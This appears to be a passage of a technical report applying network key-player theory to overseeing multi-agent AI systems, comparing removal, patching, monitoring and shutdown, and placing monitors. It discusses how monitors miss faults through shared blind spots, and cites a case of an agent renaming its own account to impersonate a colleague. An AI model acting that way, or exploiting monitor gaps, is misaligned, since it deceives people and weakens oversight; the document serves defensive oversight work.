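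The difference comes from m_ii, which is 2.08 for a gateway and 1.67 for the router. A gateway belongs to a tightly connected team, so routes that pass through it repeatedly account for much of its centrality. Removing the gateway cuts each of these routes only once. More of the router's centrality comes from routes that do not return to it.

When spillovers are weak, an overseer can simply choose the agent whose removal leaves the fewest links. Ballester and colleagues proved in the 2004 paper that this agent is the key player as β approaches zero. Here it is a gateway, because removing one leaves 19 links, while removing the router leaves 20. Solving the equations for intermediate values of β shows that the key player changes from a gateway to the router at β ≈ 0.191. An overseer who estimated β at 0.19 when it was really 0.2 would choose a gateway instead of the router, but the mistake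 would leave only 1.33 more units of harm, out of an original 91.67.

Removing the right agent may prevent little more harm than removing one at random. At β = 0.2, the average intercentrality of the 11 agents is 36.27, so removing the router prevents about 15% more harm than a random removal. In the firm with five agents, removing agent A prevents 67% more. The calculation helps more when the scores are more unequal. The evidence that it beats simpler rules in practice comes from people and firms. According to *Key Players*, removing the key player does better than removing the most active one.

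### One-way links and unequal own risks

Dependencies between AI systems are rarely symmetric, so an overseer will usually need a different version of the score. Ballester and colleagues note that for one-way links it is

c_i = exposure × reach / m_ii

The argument about reducing a system's harm to zero still works when links are one-way. The harm at the system equals its exposure, and the benefit of each unit of reduction still equals the system's reach.

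The ring of retriever, analyst and writer shows what m_ii does. At β = 0.5, each system has an exposure of 2 and a reach of 2, so their product is 4. Harm can also travel round the ring, and each full circuit multiplies it by 0.125, so m_ii is 1/(1 − 0.125), or about 1.14. Dividing 4 by m_ii gives a score of 3.5. Removing any one system lowers the total by the same amount, from 6 to 2.5, because only a chain of two systems remains.

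The symmetric formula can rank the wrong system first when links run one way. In the open chain at β = 0.5, squaring each system's exposure gives the writer the highest score, 3.06, though removing the writer prevents only 1.75 units of harm. Squaring each system's reach instead puts the retriever first with the same score, and removing it also prevents only 1.75 units. The analyst is the best system to remove, but it ranks second both times.

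If own risks differ, the system's actual harm h_i takes the place of its exposure:

c_i = h_i × reach / m_ii

Sun and colleagues prove this version for symmetric links, and the same argument covers one-way links. Suppose the retriever's own risk in the open chain is 2, while the other two systems still have a risk of 1 each. All three systems then record 2 units of harm, so incident counts don't distinguish between them. But removing the retriever prevents 3.5 units, compared with 3 for the analyst and 2 for the writer. The analyst is no longer the best choice because more of the harm now starts upstream of it.

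This version is also convenient because an organisation may already record h_i. The overseer then needs the map only for reach and m_ii. But the incident records have to be complete and show where harm occurred, not where someone first noticed it.

For a shared model, reach should again count only the harm at the agents that use it. No version of the score accounts for the service lost when a system is removed.

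### Why the two best targets may not be the best pair

An overseer who can afford to remove two systems might take the top two from the list. In the network of 11 agents at β = 0.2, these are the router and a gateway. Ballester and colleagues calculated the score of every kind of pair in the 2004 paper, and five kinds are enough to show the problem:

| Pair removed | Harm prevented | Harm left |
|---|---|---|
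| One gateway from each team | 67.22 | 24.44 |
| A gateway and an inner agent from the other team | 64.01 | 27.66 |
| One inner agent from each team | 59.39 | 32.28 |
| The router and any other agent | 56.67 | 35.00 |
| Both gateways of one team | 50.42 | 41.25 |

The router is the best single target, but the best pair does not include it. Even two inner agents from different teams, which have the lowest individual scores, are a better pair than the router and a gateway.

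The reason is that two agents' scores overlap when routes pass through both. The router's score and a gateway's score add up to 82.00, but removing both prevents only 56.67, because the sum counts the 25.33 from shared routes twice. Two gateways in different teams have scores that add up to 80.67, but they overlap by only 13.44, so removing both prevents more. Removing the router separates the teams, so the next removal can help only one of them.

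Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2010), in *Delinquent Networks*, extended the theory from a key player to a *key group*, the set of a given size whose removal lowers the total the most. The 2021 paper by Sun and colleagues gives a formula for a group's score, and Sun, Zhao and Zhou (2025), in *Influence and Connectivity in Networks*, extend it to one-way links. With unequal own risks as well, it becomes

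c_S = r_Sᵀ (M_SS)⁻¹ h_S

Here S is the group, r_S lists the reach of each member, and h_S lists the harm at each. M_SS is the part of (I − βG)⁻¹ whose rows and columns correspond to the group's members. Its off-diagonal entries measure the routes between members, and therefore how much their scores overlap. If two groups of the same size have the same centralities, the group with fewer routes between its members is at least as good a target.

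The 2021 paper gives another example, with ten players who each have three links. At β = 0.2, all ten have a centrality of 2.5 and differ only in how many of their routes lead back to them. Removing either of the two players with the highest individual scores would prevent 5.35 units of harm, but removing both would prevent only 8.75. Removing the best pair, which includes neither of them, would prevent 10.29.

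### What greedy selection guarantees

A *greedy* search removes the single system whose removal helps most, recalculates every score in the remaining network, and repeats until the budget runs out. In the ten-player example, it prevents 10.21 units of harm, within 1% of the best pair. Among the 11 agents, it removes the router first and prevents 56.67 units in total, about 16% less than the best possible choice.

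An overseer who ranks the systems once and picks the top two ignores the connections between them. Sun and colleagues give this as the reason greedy methods fail, but a greedy search that recalculates after each removal does account for overlap with the systems it has already chosen. Its weakness is that it can't undo its first choice, even when a later choice makes the first a poor one.

Greedy selection can fall short of the best possible choice by only a limited amount. A group's score is the total weight of all the routes that touch at least one of its members. The more systems the group contains, the fewer untouched routes a new member can add. Mathematicians call a function with such diminishing returns *submodular*. *Group Centrality Maximization for Large-scale Graphs* (2019) uses a well-known theorem on submodular functions to justify greedy search for a related score that counts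 routes. For removals, the theorem guarantees at least 75% of the greatest possible reduction with two targets, and at least 63% with any number.

The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the harm prevented and says nothing directly about the harm left. Among the 11 agents, greedy selection achieves 84% of the best reduction but leaves 35 units of harm instead of 24.44, which is 43% more.
- It assumes that every removal costs the same. If one system costs ten times as much to take out as another, the plain greedy rule can do much worse.
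- It requires links that pass harm on. If some links reduce harm, as when one agent corrects another's mistakes, removing a second system can raise the total.
- It compares greedy selection with the best group on the map, so it gives no protection against errors in the map.

For small groups, an overseer can avoid the problem by checking every combination. The 11 agents form only 55 pairs. Choosing five systems from 50 gives about 2.1 million combinations, which is still manageable because the group formula needs only a five-by-five matrix for each one. Choosing ten gives more than 10 billion. Hiller (2020), in *Targeting in Adaptive Networks*, reports that *Delinquent Networks* proves the general problem NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

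For larger groups, the overseer can start with the greedy answer and try swapping each chosen system for each of the others, keeping any swap that lowers the total. If the greedy answer is the router and a gateway, one swap, replacing the router with a gateway from the other team, gives the best pair. Swapping won't always find the best group, but it never makes the greedy answer worse. The overseer also doesn't have to invert the whole matrix again after each removal. When system i is removed, the entry m_jk for any two remaining systems j and k falls by m_ji × m_ik / m_ii.

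### When spillovers are very strong

The score has another weakness in networks where harm circulates strongly. *How to Determine Key Players when Spillovers are Large* (Zenou, 2025) shows that intercentrality then grows without limit and no longer ranks any player as more important than another.

The result follows from the leading eigenvector, the pattern that harm settles into after circulating for a long time. Let μ be the largest eigenvalue of a connected network with symmetric links. Let v be its eigenvector, scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, and let s be the sum of its entries. As βμ approaches 1:

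1. (I − βG)⁻¹ ≈ vvᵀ / (1 − βμ)
2. B_i ≈ s v_i / (1 − βμ), and m_ii ≈ v_i² / (1 − βμ)
3. c_i = B_i² / m_ii ≈ s² / (1 − βμ)

The system's own entry v_i cancels out in the last line, so every system has nearly the same score. Near the limit, most of the total comes from very long routes. These eventually pass through every system, so removing any one system cuts almost all of them.

Bonacich centrality does not collapse in this way. After rescaling, it converges to the leading eigenvector, as *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) also explains. That vector's entries can differ a good deal from one system to another.

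How much this matters to an overseer depends on whether the aim is a large reduction or a small remainder. In the network of 11 agents, μ is about 4.404, so β has to stay below about 0.227. (Ballester and colleagues put the limit at about 0.213, which is too low for this network.) As β approaches 0.227, the totals are:

| β | Harm with no removal | Without the router | Without a gateway | Without an inner agent | Highest score exceeds lowest by |
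|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 91.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 59.0 | 28% |
| 0.220 | 351 | 83.3 | 103.5 | 132.8 | 23% |
| 0.227 | 38,804 | 108.7 | 169.7 | 248.6 | 0.4% |

In the last row, the scores are almost equal, as Zenou's result predicts, because all three removals prevent more than 99% of a huge total harm. But removing an inner agent leaves more than twice as much harm as removing the router, and the gap between the best and worst removals has grown from 9 units to 140. The router still ranks first and the inner agents last. An overseer in this position should compare the harm left after each removal instead of the scores.

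Bonacich centrality still separates the candidates, but switching to it for that reason would be a mistake. At β = 0.227, a gateway's centrality is 10% higher than the router's, but removing the gateway leaves 56% more harm than removing the router.

The totals this close to the limit are too sensitive to β to use as forecasts. Raising β by about 3%, from 0.220 to 0.227, multiplies the total by 110, and no overseer will know β that precisely. In the earlier example of a marked error, 100 pairs of test runs narrowed a link's strength only to between 0.19 and 0.37.

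If β may be above the limit, the overseer can look for the removal that raises the limit most. Removing an inner agent raises it from 0.227 to about 0.235, removing a gateway to 0.237, and removing the router to 0.25. At β = 0.24, only removing the router would make the total finite again, at 250. The comparison is still useful when harm has a ceiling. In the model of Xie and colleagues, the spectral radius helps determine whether a small error grows at all, so the removal that lowers the radius most has the best chance of keeping a small error from spreading.

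## Dividing a budget across many systems

Removing a system is all or nothing, but an overseer can divide a patching budget among several systems. The same money could fix every known fault in one system or the most common faults in five. The best split depends on how repair costs grow, what the overseer wants to reduce, and whether spillovers are complements or substitutes.

This section uses one example throughout, a hub agent that exchanges messages with four leaf agents, which have no contact with each other. Links run both ways at full strength, β is 0.3, and each system's own risk is 1. The harm equation gives 3.44 units of harm at the hub and 2.03 at each leaf, for a total of 11.56. Because the links are symmetric, each system's reach equals its harm.

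### The planner's problem

In the model of Galeotti and colleagues, a planner moves first and changes each player's private return from its starting value b̂_i to a new value b_i. The players then choose their actions. The planner's budget C limits the sum of the squared changes:

Σ (b_i − b̂_i)² ≤ C

With squared costs, halving a system's own risk costs a quarter as much as removing it. This suits repairs where the first few fixes are easy and the last faults are expensive to find. In the example, a budget of 1 can remove all of one system's own risk.

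The planner wants to raise welfare, the sum of the players' payoffs. In the paper's main examples, welfare is proportional to the sum of the squared actions. The average squared action equals the square of the average action plus the variance, so the planner gains from uneven activity as well as from high activity. Someone overseeing AI systems for faults has no such reason to want uneven activity.

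### Splitting the network into patterns

A change at one system affects its neighbours, then their neighbours, so the effects of several changes are hard to separate. Galeotti and colleagues separate them using patterns of change that keep their shape as they pass through the network. These patterns are the eigenvectors of G, also called its *principal components*. Passing a component through the links once multiplies it by its eigenvalue λ, and adding up the effects along all routes multiplies it by 1/(1 − βλ).

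| Pattern in the example | λ | Amplification | Amplification squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub 2, each leaf 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Hub 0, leaves differ and sum to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hub 2, each leaf −1 | −2 | 0.625 | 0.39 |

If every system has an own risk of 1, these risks equal 0.75 times the top pattern minus 0.25 times the bottom one. Amplifying each pattern separately and combining the results gives the hub 3.75 − 0.31 = 3.44 units of harm and each leaf 1.88 + 0.16 = 2.03, as before.

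Welfare depends on squared actions, so the return on changing component k depends on the squared amplification:

α_k = 1/(1 − βλ_k)²

The main theorem states how far the best plan changes each component, as a fraction of its starting size:

x_k = wα_k / (p − wα_k)

Here w is positive if the planner wants more activity and negative if they want less. The number p is the value of a little more budget, set so that the plan spends exactly C. Components with a larger α change by a larger fraction. A component that makes up much of the starting returns also changes by a larger absolute amount, because x_k multiplies its starting size.

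With complements (β above zero), α is largest for the first component, which has the highest eigenvalue, and with substitutes it is largest for the last. As the budget grows, a planner who wants more activity concentrates almost entirely on the component with the largest α. With complements, the planner ends up changing each player's returns in proportion to that player's eigenvector centrality. With substitutes, the planner raises some players' returns and lowers those of most of their neighbours, so that neighbours don't crowd each other out.

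The first eigenvector in the example gives the hub twice the change of a leaf. Since spending is the square of the change, the hub gets 4 parts in 8, or 50% of the money. It gets about 48% when the budget is tiny. (The theorem assumes that all eigenvalues differ, and the example has three zeros. This does no harm here, because equal own risks contain none of the zero-eigenvalue patterns.)

Galeotti and colleagues also work out how large a budget has to be before the eigenvector alone is good enough. It comes within a fraction ε of the best achievable welfare if

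C > (2‖b̂‖²/ε) × (α₁/α₂ − 1)⁻²

where ‖b̂‖² is the sum of the squared starting returns and α₂ belongs to the second component. For ε = 5%, the threshold is 7.3 in the example. In the network of 11 agents in two teams, at β = 0.2, it is about 133. Two loosely connected teams amplify changes almost as strongly when they move in opposite directions as when they move together, so the starting returns continue to matter until the budget is very large.

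*Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2025) extends the method to actions that vary over time and to networks too large to handle player by player. It again solves for each component separately.

### Lowering harm instead of raising welfare

The large-budget result does not apply to an overseer who wants to reduce harm. Own risk can't fall below zero, and removing all of it takes a budget of 5 in the example and 11 in the two-team network, both well below the thresholds above.

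An overseer might want to lower the sum of squared harms if one badly failing system is worse than several slightly faulty ones. The theorem still applies, with w negative, but a larger budget now makes the plan less like the first eigenvector. The hub's share of spending starts at about 48%, falls to 46% at a budget of 1, and reaches 20% at a budget of 5, when every system is clean.

If the aim is to lower total harm, the cut in each system's own risk should be proportional to its reach, and components aren't needed. Cutting own risk at system i by one unit lowers the total by its reach, r_i. When the cut is already y_i, a little more costs 2y_i per unit, so each extra unit of money prevents r_i/(2y_i) of harm. The budget is well spent when this ratio is equal across systems, which makes y_i proportional to r_i. In a 2019 draft of their paper, Galeotti and colleagues note the same result: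 with quadratic costs, a planner who cares about the sum of actions targets people in proportion to their Bonacich centrality.

The cuts at the hub and a leaf are therefore in the ratio 3.44 to 2.03. Squaring gives the hub about 42% of the money. With a budget of 1, the possible splits compare as follows:

| How the overseer divides the budget | Hub's share of spending | Harm prevented, out of 11.56 |
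|---|---|---|
| Cuts proportional to reach | 42% | 5.32 |
| Cuts proportional to the first eigenvector | 50% | 5.30 |
| Equal cuts | 20% | 5.17 |
| Everything on the hub | 100% | 3.44 |

The two network rules work almost equally well here, and equal cuts lose only 3% of the benefit. Spending the whole budget on the hub, the most central system, is much worse, because removing the last faults there takes far more of the budget than removing the first faults elsewhere. Above a budget of about 2.4, the reach rule would cut the hub's own risk below zero, so the overseer should stop at zero and divide the rest equally among the leaves.

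If every system has the same total link strength, all reaches are equal, and so are all entries of the first eigenvector. Both rules then reduce to equal cuts.

The reach rule works unchanged for one-way links. In the chain from retriever to analyst to writer at β = 0.5, reaches of 1.75, 1.5 and 1 give spending shares of 49%, 36% and 16%. The first eigenvector doesn't help here because the chain has no loop. Galeotti and colleagues handle one-way links by replacing eigenvectors with the singular vectors of I − βG, but an overseer needs these only when the aim involves squared harm.

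Maximizing welfare can also mean encouraging a harmful activity. In the 2019 draft's example, each person's smoking encourages their friends to smoke and damages their friends' health. If the damage is large enough, the welfare-maximizing plan lowers activity along the first component but raises it along the others, because uneven activity still raises private payoffs. An overseer of AI systems who maximized developers' payoffs could likewise end up encouraging some harmful activity.

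### When every unit of repair costs the same

Quadratic costs describe some repairs poorly. If an engineer clears faults at a steady rate, removing the last tenth of a system's own risk costs the same as removing the first. The overseer should then rank systems by reach per unit cost, spend on the top one until its own risk is gone, and move to the next. Any other division spends some of the money where it prevents less harm than it could elsewhere.

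If a unit of repair uses 1 unit of the budget at every system, a budget of 2.5 is enough to repair the hub, one leaf and half of another leaf, which prevents 6.48 units of harm. The leaves should be repaired first only if a unit of repair uses more than 1.69 times as much of the budget at the hub as at a leaf.

Galeotti and colleagues show in the draft that a planner who raises welfare at constant unit costs puts the whole budget on one player, who may not have the highest Bonacich centrality. That planner can raise a player's return without limit, whereas an overseer who reduces risk has to move to another system once the first system's risk reaches zero.

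The ranking can fail when repairs are all or nothing. Suppose that cleaning the hub costs 1.5, cleaning a leaf costs 1, and the budget is 2. Cleaning the hub prevents more harm per unit of cost, but it prevents only 3.44 units in total and leaves 0.5 of the budget, which is too little to clean a leaf. Cleaning two leaves would prevent 4.06 units. With a short list of candidates, the overseer can compare the affordable combinations.

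### Own risk times reach

Completely cleaning a system prevents harm equal to its own risk times its reach. If one leaf has five times the hub's own risk, cleaning that leaf prevents 5 × 2.03 = 10.2 units of harm, while cleaning the hub prevents 3.4. If the two repairs cost the same, the leaf is the better choice whenever its own risk is more than 1.69 times the hub's.

Whether the hub and the leaf cost the same to fix depends on the repair. Replacing a faulty model with a safer one may cost the same however often the old one failed, so the overseer should rank such replacements by the system's own risk times its reach, divided by price. But if staff have to find and fix each fault separately, fixing the leaf takes five times as much work, and fixing the hub still prevents more harm per unit of work.

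The quadratic cost in the planner's problem depends on the absolute size of a cut, so a partial repair from 5 to 4.5 costs the same as a full repair from 0.5 to 0. An overseer who wants to lower total harm would then give the risky leaf no more than the other leaves, at least until the others were clean. This cost assumption looks wrong for many software repairs, where a single fix may remove a tenth of all failures, however many there are.

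If the cost instead depends on the square of the fraction removed, the same reasoning as before shows that the fraction to remove from each system is proportional to its own risk times its reach. With the risky leaf and a budget of 1, the overseer would remove 90% of the risky leaf's own risk, 30% of the hub's and 18% of each other leaf's. The risky leaf would receive 81% of the money and the hub 9%.

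### When agents copy one another's errors

The sections on lowering harm assume that spillovers are complements, as they are when agents copy errors. Xie and colleagues estimated the chance that an error passes along a link in one round at 37% in groups where all agents talk to each other, 67% in hub-shaped groups and 92% in chains. Agents that had adopted the error dropped it at an estimated rate of at most 2.5% per round. In five of the six frameworks tested, every agent ended up with the error, even in some groups that included a reviewer.

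The first eigenvector is more clearly useful for finding where an error would be most dangerous than for dividing a budget. Xie and colleagues show that a small error initially grows along this eigenvector, so an error is most dangerous if it starts at the agent with the largest entry. The eigenvector still ranks the starting points when the harm equation gives no finite total. This happens, for example, with a hub, four leaves and β at 0.67, where β times the largest eigenvalue is 1.34, which is above 1.

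*Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) let agents form their own network and then held it fixed. False answers from central agents spread faster and reached more of the group than those from peripheral agents, which often did not spread. When reliable agents held the central positions, other agents were more likely to revise their answers towards the facts.

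### When one party's checks replace another's

Safety work can have the opposite kind of spillover. A firm that builds on a supplier's model may check less because the supplier checks more. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes one model provider that serves several competing firms. The provider invests in safety first, and each firm then adds enough to reach the level that maximises its own profit. If a firm wants 100 units of safety and the provider's work is worth 40 to it, the firm adds 60. If the provider raises its contribution to 60, the firm cuts its own to 40.

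Final safety therefore stays at 100 until the provider alone supplies more than 100. A rule that moved the provider from 40 to 60 would save the firms money without making their products safer. A minimum standard above 100 for the finished products would raise safety. The model covers everyday accidents rather than catastrophes and assumes perfect enforcement.

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, find that a safety standard for finished products can make them less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general system and a specialist adapts it. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 2, split equally, and each party pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so final safety is 1 and each party makes a profit of 0.75.

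Suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.8. The developer can leave the specialist to meet that standard alone and earn 0.8 instead of 0.75. Final safety then falls from 1 to 0.8. If the regulator instead requires 0.6 from the developer and 1.2 from the specialist, final safety rises to 1.2 and both earn 0.84.

Tsoy's model does not produce this backfiring. He attributes the difference to the simpler investment costs and lack of direct competition between firms in Laufer and colleagues' model. Both papers are theoretical, so they don't show how often real suppliers and customers behave this way. In both models, though, paying for more safety work at one point in a supply chain can reduce it at another.

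Agents may cut back on checking too. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) ran 22,500 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4. Each model had to either work through a logic check or go along with others. The study reports a tipping point at an "interaction depth" of about 2, beyond which conformity prevailed. The models did not exchange messages live, so the trials are weaker evidence about working teams.

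If agents do behave like this in teams, their checks are substitutes and their errors are complements, so the sign of β depends on which activity the overseer measures, even for the same pair of agents.

### Getting the sign wrong

Suppose the activity in the example is hours of checking and the true value of β is −0.3. The hub has a private return of 2 and each leaf has one of 1, so that everyone does some checking. The hub then checks for 1.25 hours and each leaf for 0.63.

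An overseer who thinks β is +0.3 would expect one more unit of encouragement at the hub to add 3.44 hours of checking in total. Instead, the hub adds 1.56 hours, each leaf cuts 0.47, and total checking falls by 0.31 hours. The same encouragement at a leaf would have raised the total by 1.09 hours.

Spreading the budget limits the damage. With quadratic costs and a budget of 1, dividing the money according to the reaches for β = +0.3 adds 1.47 hours, compared with 2.21 for the best split, which spends 98% of the money on the leaves and the rest on slightly discouraging the hub. An overseer can also make the opposite mistake. If the activity is harm and β is really +0.3, spending only on the leaves prevents 4.06 units of harm instead of 5.32.

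A planner who raises welfare with a large budget has more to lose from getting the sign of β wrong, because the sign alone determines whether to target the first or last eigenvector. At β = −0.3, the two patterns swap amplification factors. Pushing the hub and leaves in the same direction then has a squared amplification of 0.39, a sixteenth of that from pushing them in opposite directions.

However, it may be better to count the protection each system receives than the hours of checking. In the snow-clearing example from Galeotti and colleagues, people also benefit from their neighbours' efforts, and β is −0.3 if an hour of a neighbour's work is worth 0.6 of an hour of one's own. Measured by protection, encouraging the hub adds 2.31 units and encouraging a leaf adds 0.91, so the hub becomes the better target. But if the leaves cut back because they wrongly assume that the hub's checks cover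 them, those checks don't make up for the lost hours.

Many maps will contain both kinds of link. *Network Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (2026) allows positive and negative spillovers in one model. An overseer can do the same by entering substitutes as negative numbers in G and calculating reach as before, provided the sum over routes still converges. To find the sign of a link, the overseer can increase checking at one system in a test copy and record whether its neighbours check more or less.

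## Choosing between monitoring, patching and constraining

The best system to patch is often the wrong one to monitor or shut down, because a patch fixes only a system's own faults, while monitoring it or shutting it down can also stop faults it would pass on from other systems.

### One network, three tools

Suppose a firm handles customer requests with seven systems. Intake agents A, B and C each read a third of the requests and pass them to a router, D. The router sends half the requests to agent E and half to agent F. E and F issue refunds and book deliveries, then record each action in a ledger, G. For every 1,000 tasks, 10 faults start at A, 2 each at B and C, and 1 each at D, E and F. All of these faults pass downstream uncorrected, so 17 tasks in 1,000 end in a harmful action.

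The table shows how many harmful actions each tool prevents per 1,000 tasks when the overseer applies it to a single system. The monitor catches 80% of the faults in a system's output and blocks them. At E and F, it reads each proposed action before the agent carries it out.

| System | Complete patch | Monitor | Shutdown | Tasks lost in a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 10 | 333 |
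| B or C | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 333 |
| D | 1 | 12 | 17 | 1,000 |
| E or F | 1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 500 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(Shutting down an intake agent would also leave D, E and F with a third less work, and so with about one fault fewer between them. The table ignores this.)

A is the best system to patch, and even halving its faults prevents 5 harmful actions. Patching D prevents just 1, because 14 of the 15 faults that leave D started elsewhere. But D is the best place for a single monitor, since all 15 pass through it. A monitor at G would find more faults (13.6) than one anywhere else, but only after the refunds and deliveries had gone out.

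Shutting down D prevents the most harm, so the key-player rule of Ballester and colleagues would select it, but shutting down D would mean closing this firm's business.

A shutdown prevents fewer harmful actions when another system takes over the work. If B and C take over A's requests and make mistakes at their usual rate, they add 2 faults. Shutting down A then prevents 8 harmful actions instead of 10, and the firm loses no tasks. But if F takes over E's work, shutting down E prevents none. F receives all 15 faults from D and makes 2 of its own because it has twice the work, so 17 tasks in 1,000 still go wrong.

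Constraints can also be narrower than a shutdown. If 8 of A's 10 faults came from requests with attachments, and such requests made up a fifth of its work, refusing them would prevent 8 harmful actions and lose only 67 tasks.

Another option is to cut a single link. Sun and colleagues show that any change to the links has the same effect on harm as some set of patches to the systems at their ends. Cutting a one-way link works like patching the receiver by the amount of harm that used to arrive over it. In a network without loops, the harm prevented is therefore

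harm at the sender × strength of the link × reach of the receiver

In the earlier chain from retriever to analyst to writer, with β at 0.5, cutting the link from analyst to writer prevents 1.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 units of harm. Removing the analyst prevents 2.25 units but also loses the analyst's work. If harm can travel back from receiver i to sender j, the overseer should divide the product by 1 + βG_ij m_ji. An agent that chooses its own contacts may find another route to the receiver after a link is cut.

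### Seeing a fault in time to stop it

If staff can reverse a share r of the harm that a monitor at the ledger finds, the monitor is worth as much as preventing 13.6r harmful actions, compared with 12 for the monitor at D. The ledger is therefore the better choice only when r is above 88%. Staff might be able to reverse that much of the harm when it involves the firm's own records, but probably not when it involves refunds to fraudsters.

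Monitoring both E and F before they act catches the same 13.6 faults as the ledger monitor, and catches all of them in time. The two monitors read 500 tasks each, so together they read no more than a single monitor at D, but every refund and delivery has to wait for a check.

Detection also has to lead to the right response. Among the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 68 contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. An agent, tool or checker flagged a problem in 29 runs. None of the responses fully removed the mistaken belief or other faulty state, and only 4 removed part of it. Typically, the agents replanned their next action but kept the belief behind the mistake. A monitor at D should therefore restart a flagged task from the original request instead of asking D to retry from the same faulty summary.

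The same study suggests that monitors cover more failures but patches are often more direct. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed 74% of the failures, but it was the most direct remedy in only 11 runs. Requiring a source for every stored fact could have addressed only 38%, but it was the most direct remedy in 20. These figures come from a language model's judgments of transcripts, and nobody reran the tasks with the controls in place.

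Resetting an agent is no substitute for stopping it in time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan, brief or stopping rule that the restored agent would have followed again. In one example from the paper, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting its memory would leave the account renamed. It is unclear how often such outside effects can be reversed, because in 92 of the 95 runs no action touched a shared or outside system.

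### Adding the costs

Suppose the firm earns $1.50 per task before it counts any harm. Monitoring costs $0.20 for each task read, including the time staff spend on false alarms. Halving A's faults costs $6,000 once, and the firm will run a million tasks before it replaces A, so the patch costs $6 per 1,000 tasks. The last three columns show the net benefit per 1,000 tasks when a harmful action costs $10, $100 or $1,000:

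| Measure | Cost | Harmful actions prevented | At $10 each | At $100 each | At $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve A's faults | $6 | 5 | **$44** | $494 | $4,994 |
| Monitor A | $67 | 8 | $13 | $733 | $7,933 |
| Monitor D | $200 | 12 | −$80 | $1,000 | $11,800 |
| Monitor E and F | $200 | 13.6 | −$64 | **$1,160** | $13,400 |
| Shut down A | $500 | 10 | −$400 | $500 | $9,500 |
| Shut down D | $1,500 | 17 | −$1,330 | $200 | **$15,500** |

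When each harmful action costs little, most monitoring costs more than it saves, and the patch is best if the firm will run at least about 164,000 tasks before replacing A. With fewer tasks, monitoring A is better. At $100 per harmful action, monitoring E and F is best. At $1,000, the firm should stop the service until it can be made safer. Even with monitors at E and F, the remaining 3.4 harmful actions would cost $3,400, while the firm would earn only $1,300 after paying for the monitors.

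An overseer with $75 to spend per 1,000 tasks could both patch A and monitor it. Together these measures prevent 9 harmful actions, fewer than the 13 expected from adding their separate benefits, because the patch leaves only 5 faults that the monitor could catch.

A monitor further downstream also makes a patch less valuable. With D monitored, halving A's faults prevents only 1 more harmful action per 1,000 tasks, because the monitor would have caught the other 4. At $100 per harmful action, the patch takes 60,000 tasks to pay for itself instead of 12,000. By contrast, Sun and colleagues point out that in the linear model, the effect of several patches is the sum of their separate effects.

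### Placing several monitors

Choosing where to put monitors is a coverage problem. Each fault follows a route, and a monitor can catch only the faults whose route passes it. If every monitor catches a share q of the faults it sees, and monitors miss faults independently of each other, a set of monitors S prevents

F(S) = Σ_k f_k [1 − (1 − q)^n_k]

f_k is the number of faults that follow route k, and n_k is the number of monitors on that route. If q is 0.8, one monitor catches 80% of the faults on its route. A second monitor on the same route catches another 16%, and a third catches about 3% more.

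This is why the figures for single monitors can't be added together. By itself, a monitor at A prevents 8 harmful actions and one at E prevents 6.8. If D already has a monitor, adding one at A prevents only 1.6 more, while adding one at E prevents 2 more. E is the better place for the second monitor because it also catches faults that start after D.

The overlap is greater if monitors share blind spots, as they may when they run on the same model and read similar text. If their misses are independent, monitors at D, E and F prevent 16 harmful actions. If all three miss the same kinds of fault, they prevent 13.6, the same number as E and F would without D. If each harmful action costs $1,000, three independent monitors would have a net benefit of $15,600, slightly more than shutting down the service would. With shared blind spots, the net benefit would be only $13,200.

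### Greedy placement and its guarantee

An overseer can choose monitors by greedy search, as with removals. In the seven-system network this gives D, then E, then F, which is the best possible set of its size at each step. But if the monitors caught every fault, the search would still start with D, which stops 15, and reach only 16 with its second choice, while monitoring E and F would stop all 17.

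The 16 faults are 94% of the best possible result. Greedy search guarantees at least 75% for two monitors, as it does for two removals. The guarantee holds only if monitors have diminishing returns and adding one never reduces the harm prevented.

Engineers have used the method to place sensors in water pipes. *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* shows that many realistic goals have diminishing returns, including faster detection and protecting more people from contaminated water, so the theory applies to early detection as well as to detection itself. For AI systems, the overseer can score each detection by how much harm can still be prevented at that point. A monitor at the ledger would then get no credit for detecting an irreversible payment.

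In 2006, 13 teams competed to place sensors in a model of a city's water network with 12,527 nodes and 3.6 million contamination scenarios. The winning team relied on diminishing returns and scored 24% above the runner-up. Choosing 20 sensors by plain greedy search took about 30 hours, but a shortcut reduced this to about one hour. A sensor's extra benefit can only shrink as the set grows, so its last calculated benefit is an upper limit on its current one. The shortcut therefore skips recalculating any sensor whose old figure is below the best up-to-date one.

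An AI overseer could run the same search on past incidents and on tests with labeled errors, recording which monitors catch each fault. It should test all the candidate monitors on the same faults. The guarantee still holds if the monitors share blind spots, but multiplying their separate miss rates would then overstate how many faults they catch together.

Either property can fail in practice. Adding a monitor may make matters worse if the extra alarms overwhelm the reviewers. And if a firm blocks a task only when two monitors agree, the first monitor prevents nothing until the second is added.

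When monitors differ in cost, the overseer needs a different search. Suppose the firm can pay for 1,000 task readings for every 1,000 tasks it handles. Ranking monitors by harm prevented selects D, which uses the whole budget and prevents 12 harmful actions. Ranking them by harm prevented per task read selects A and then E, which together prevent 11.6 and leave too little budget for another monitor. The overseer should run both searches and keep the better answer, which is D. This method guarantees about 32% of the best possible result. In this example it achieves 88%, because the best choice, E and F, would prevent 13.6.

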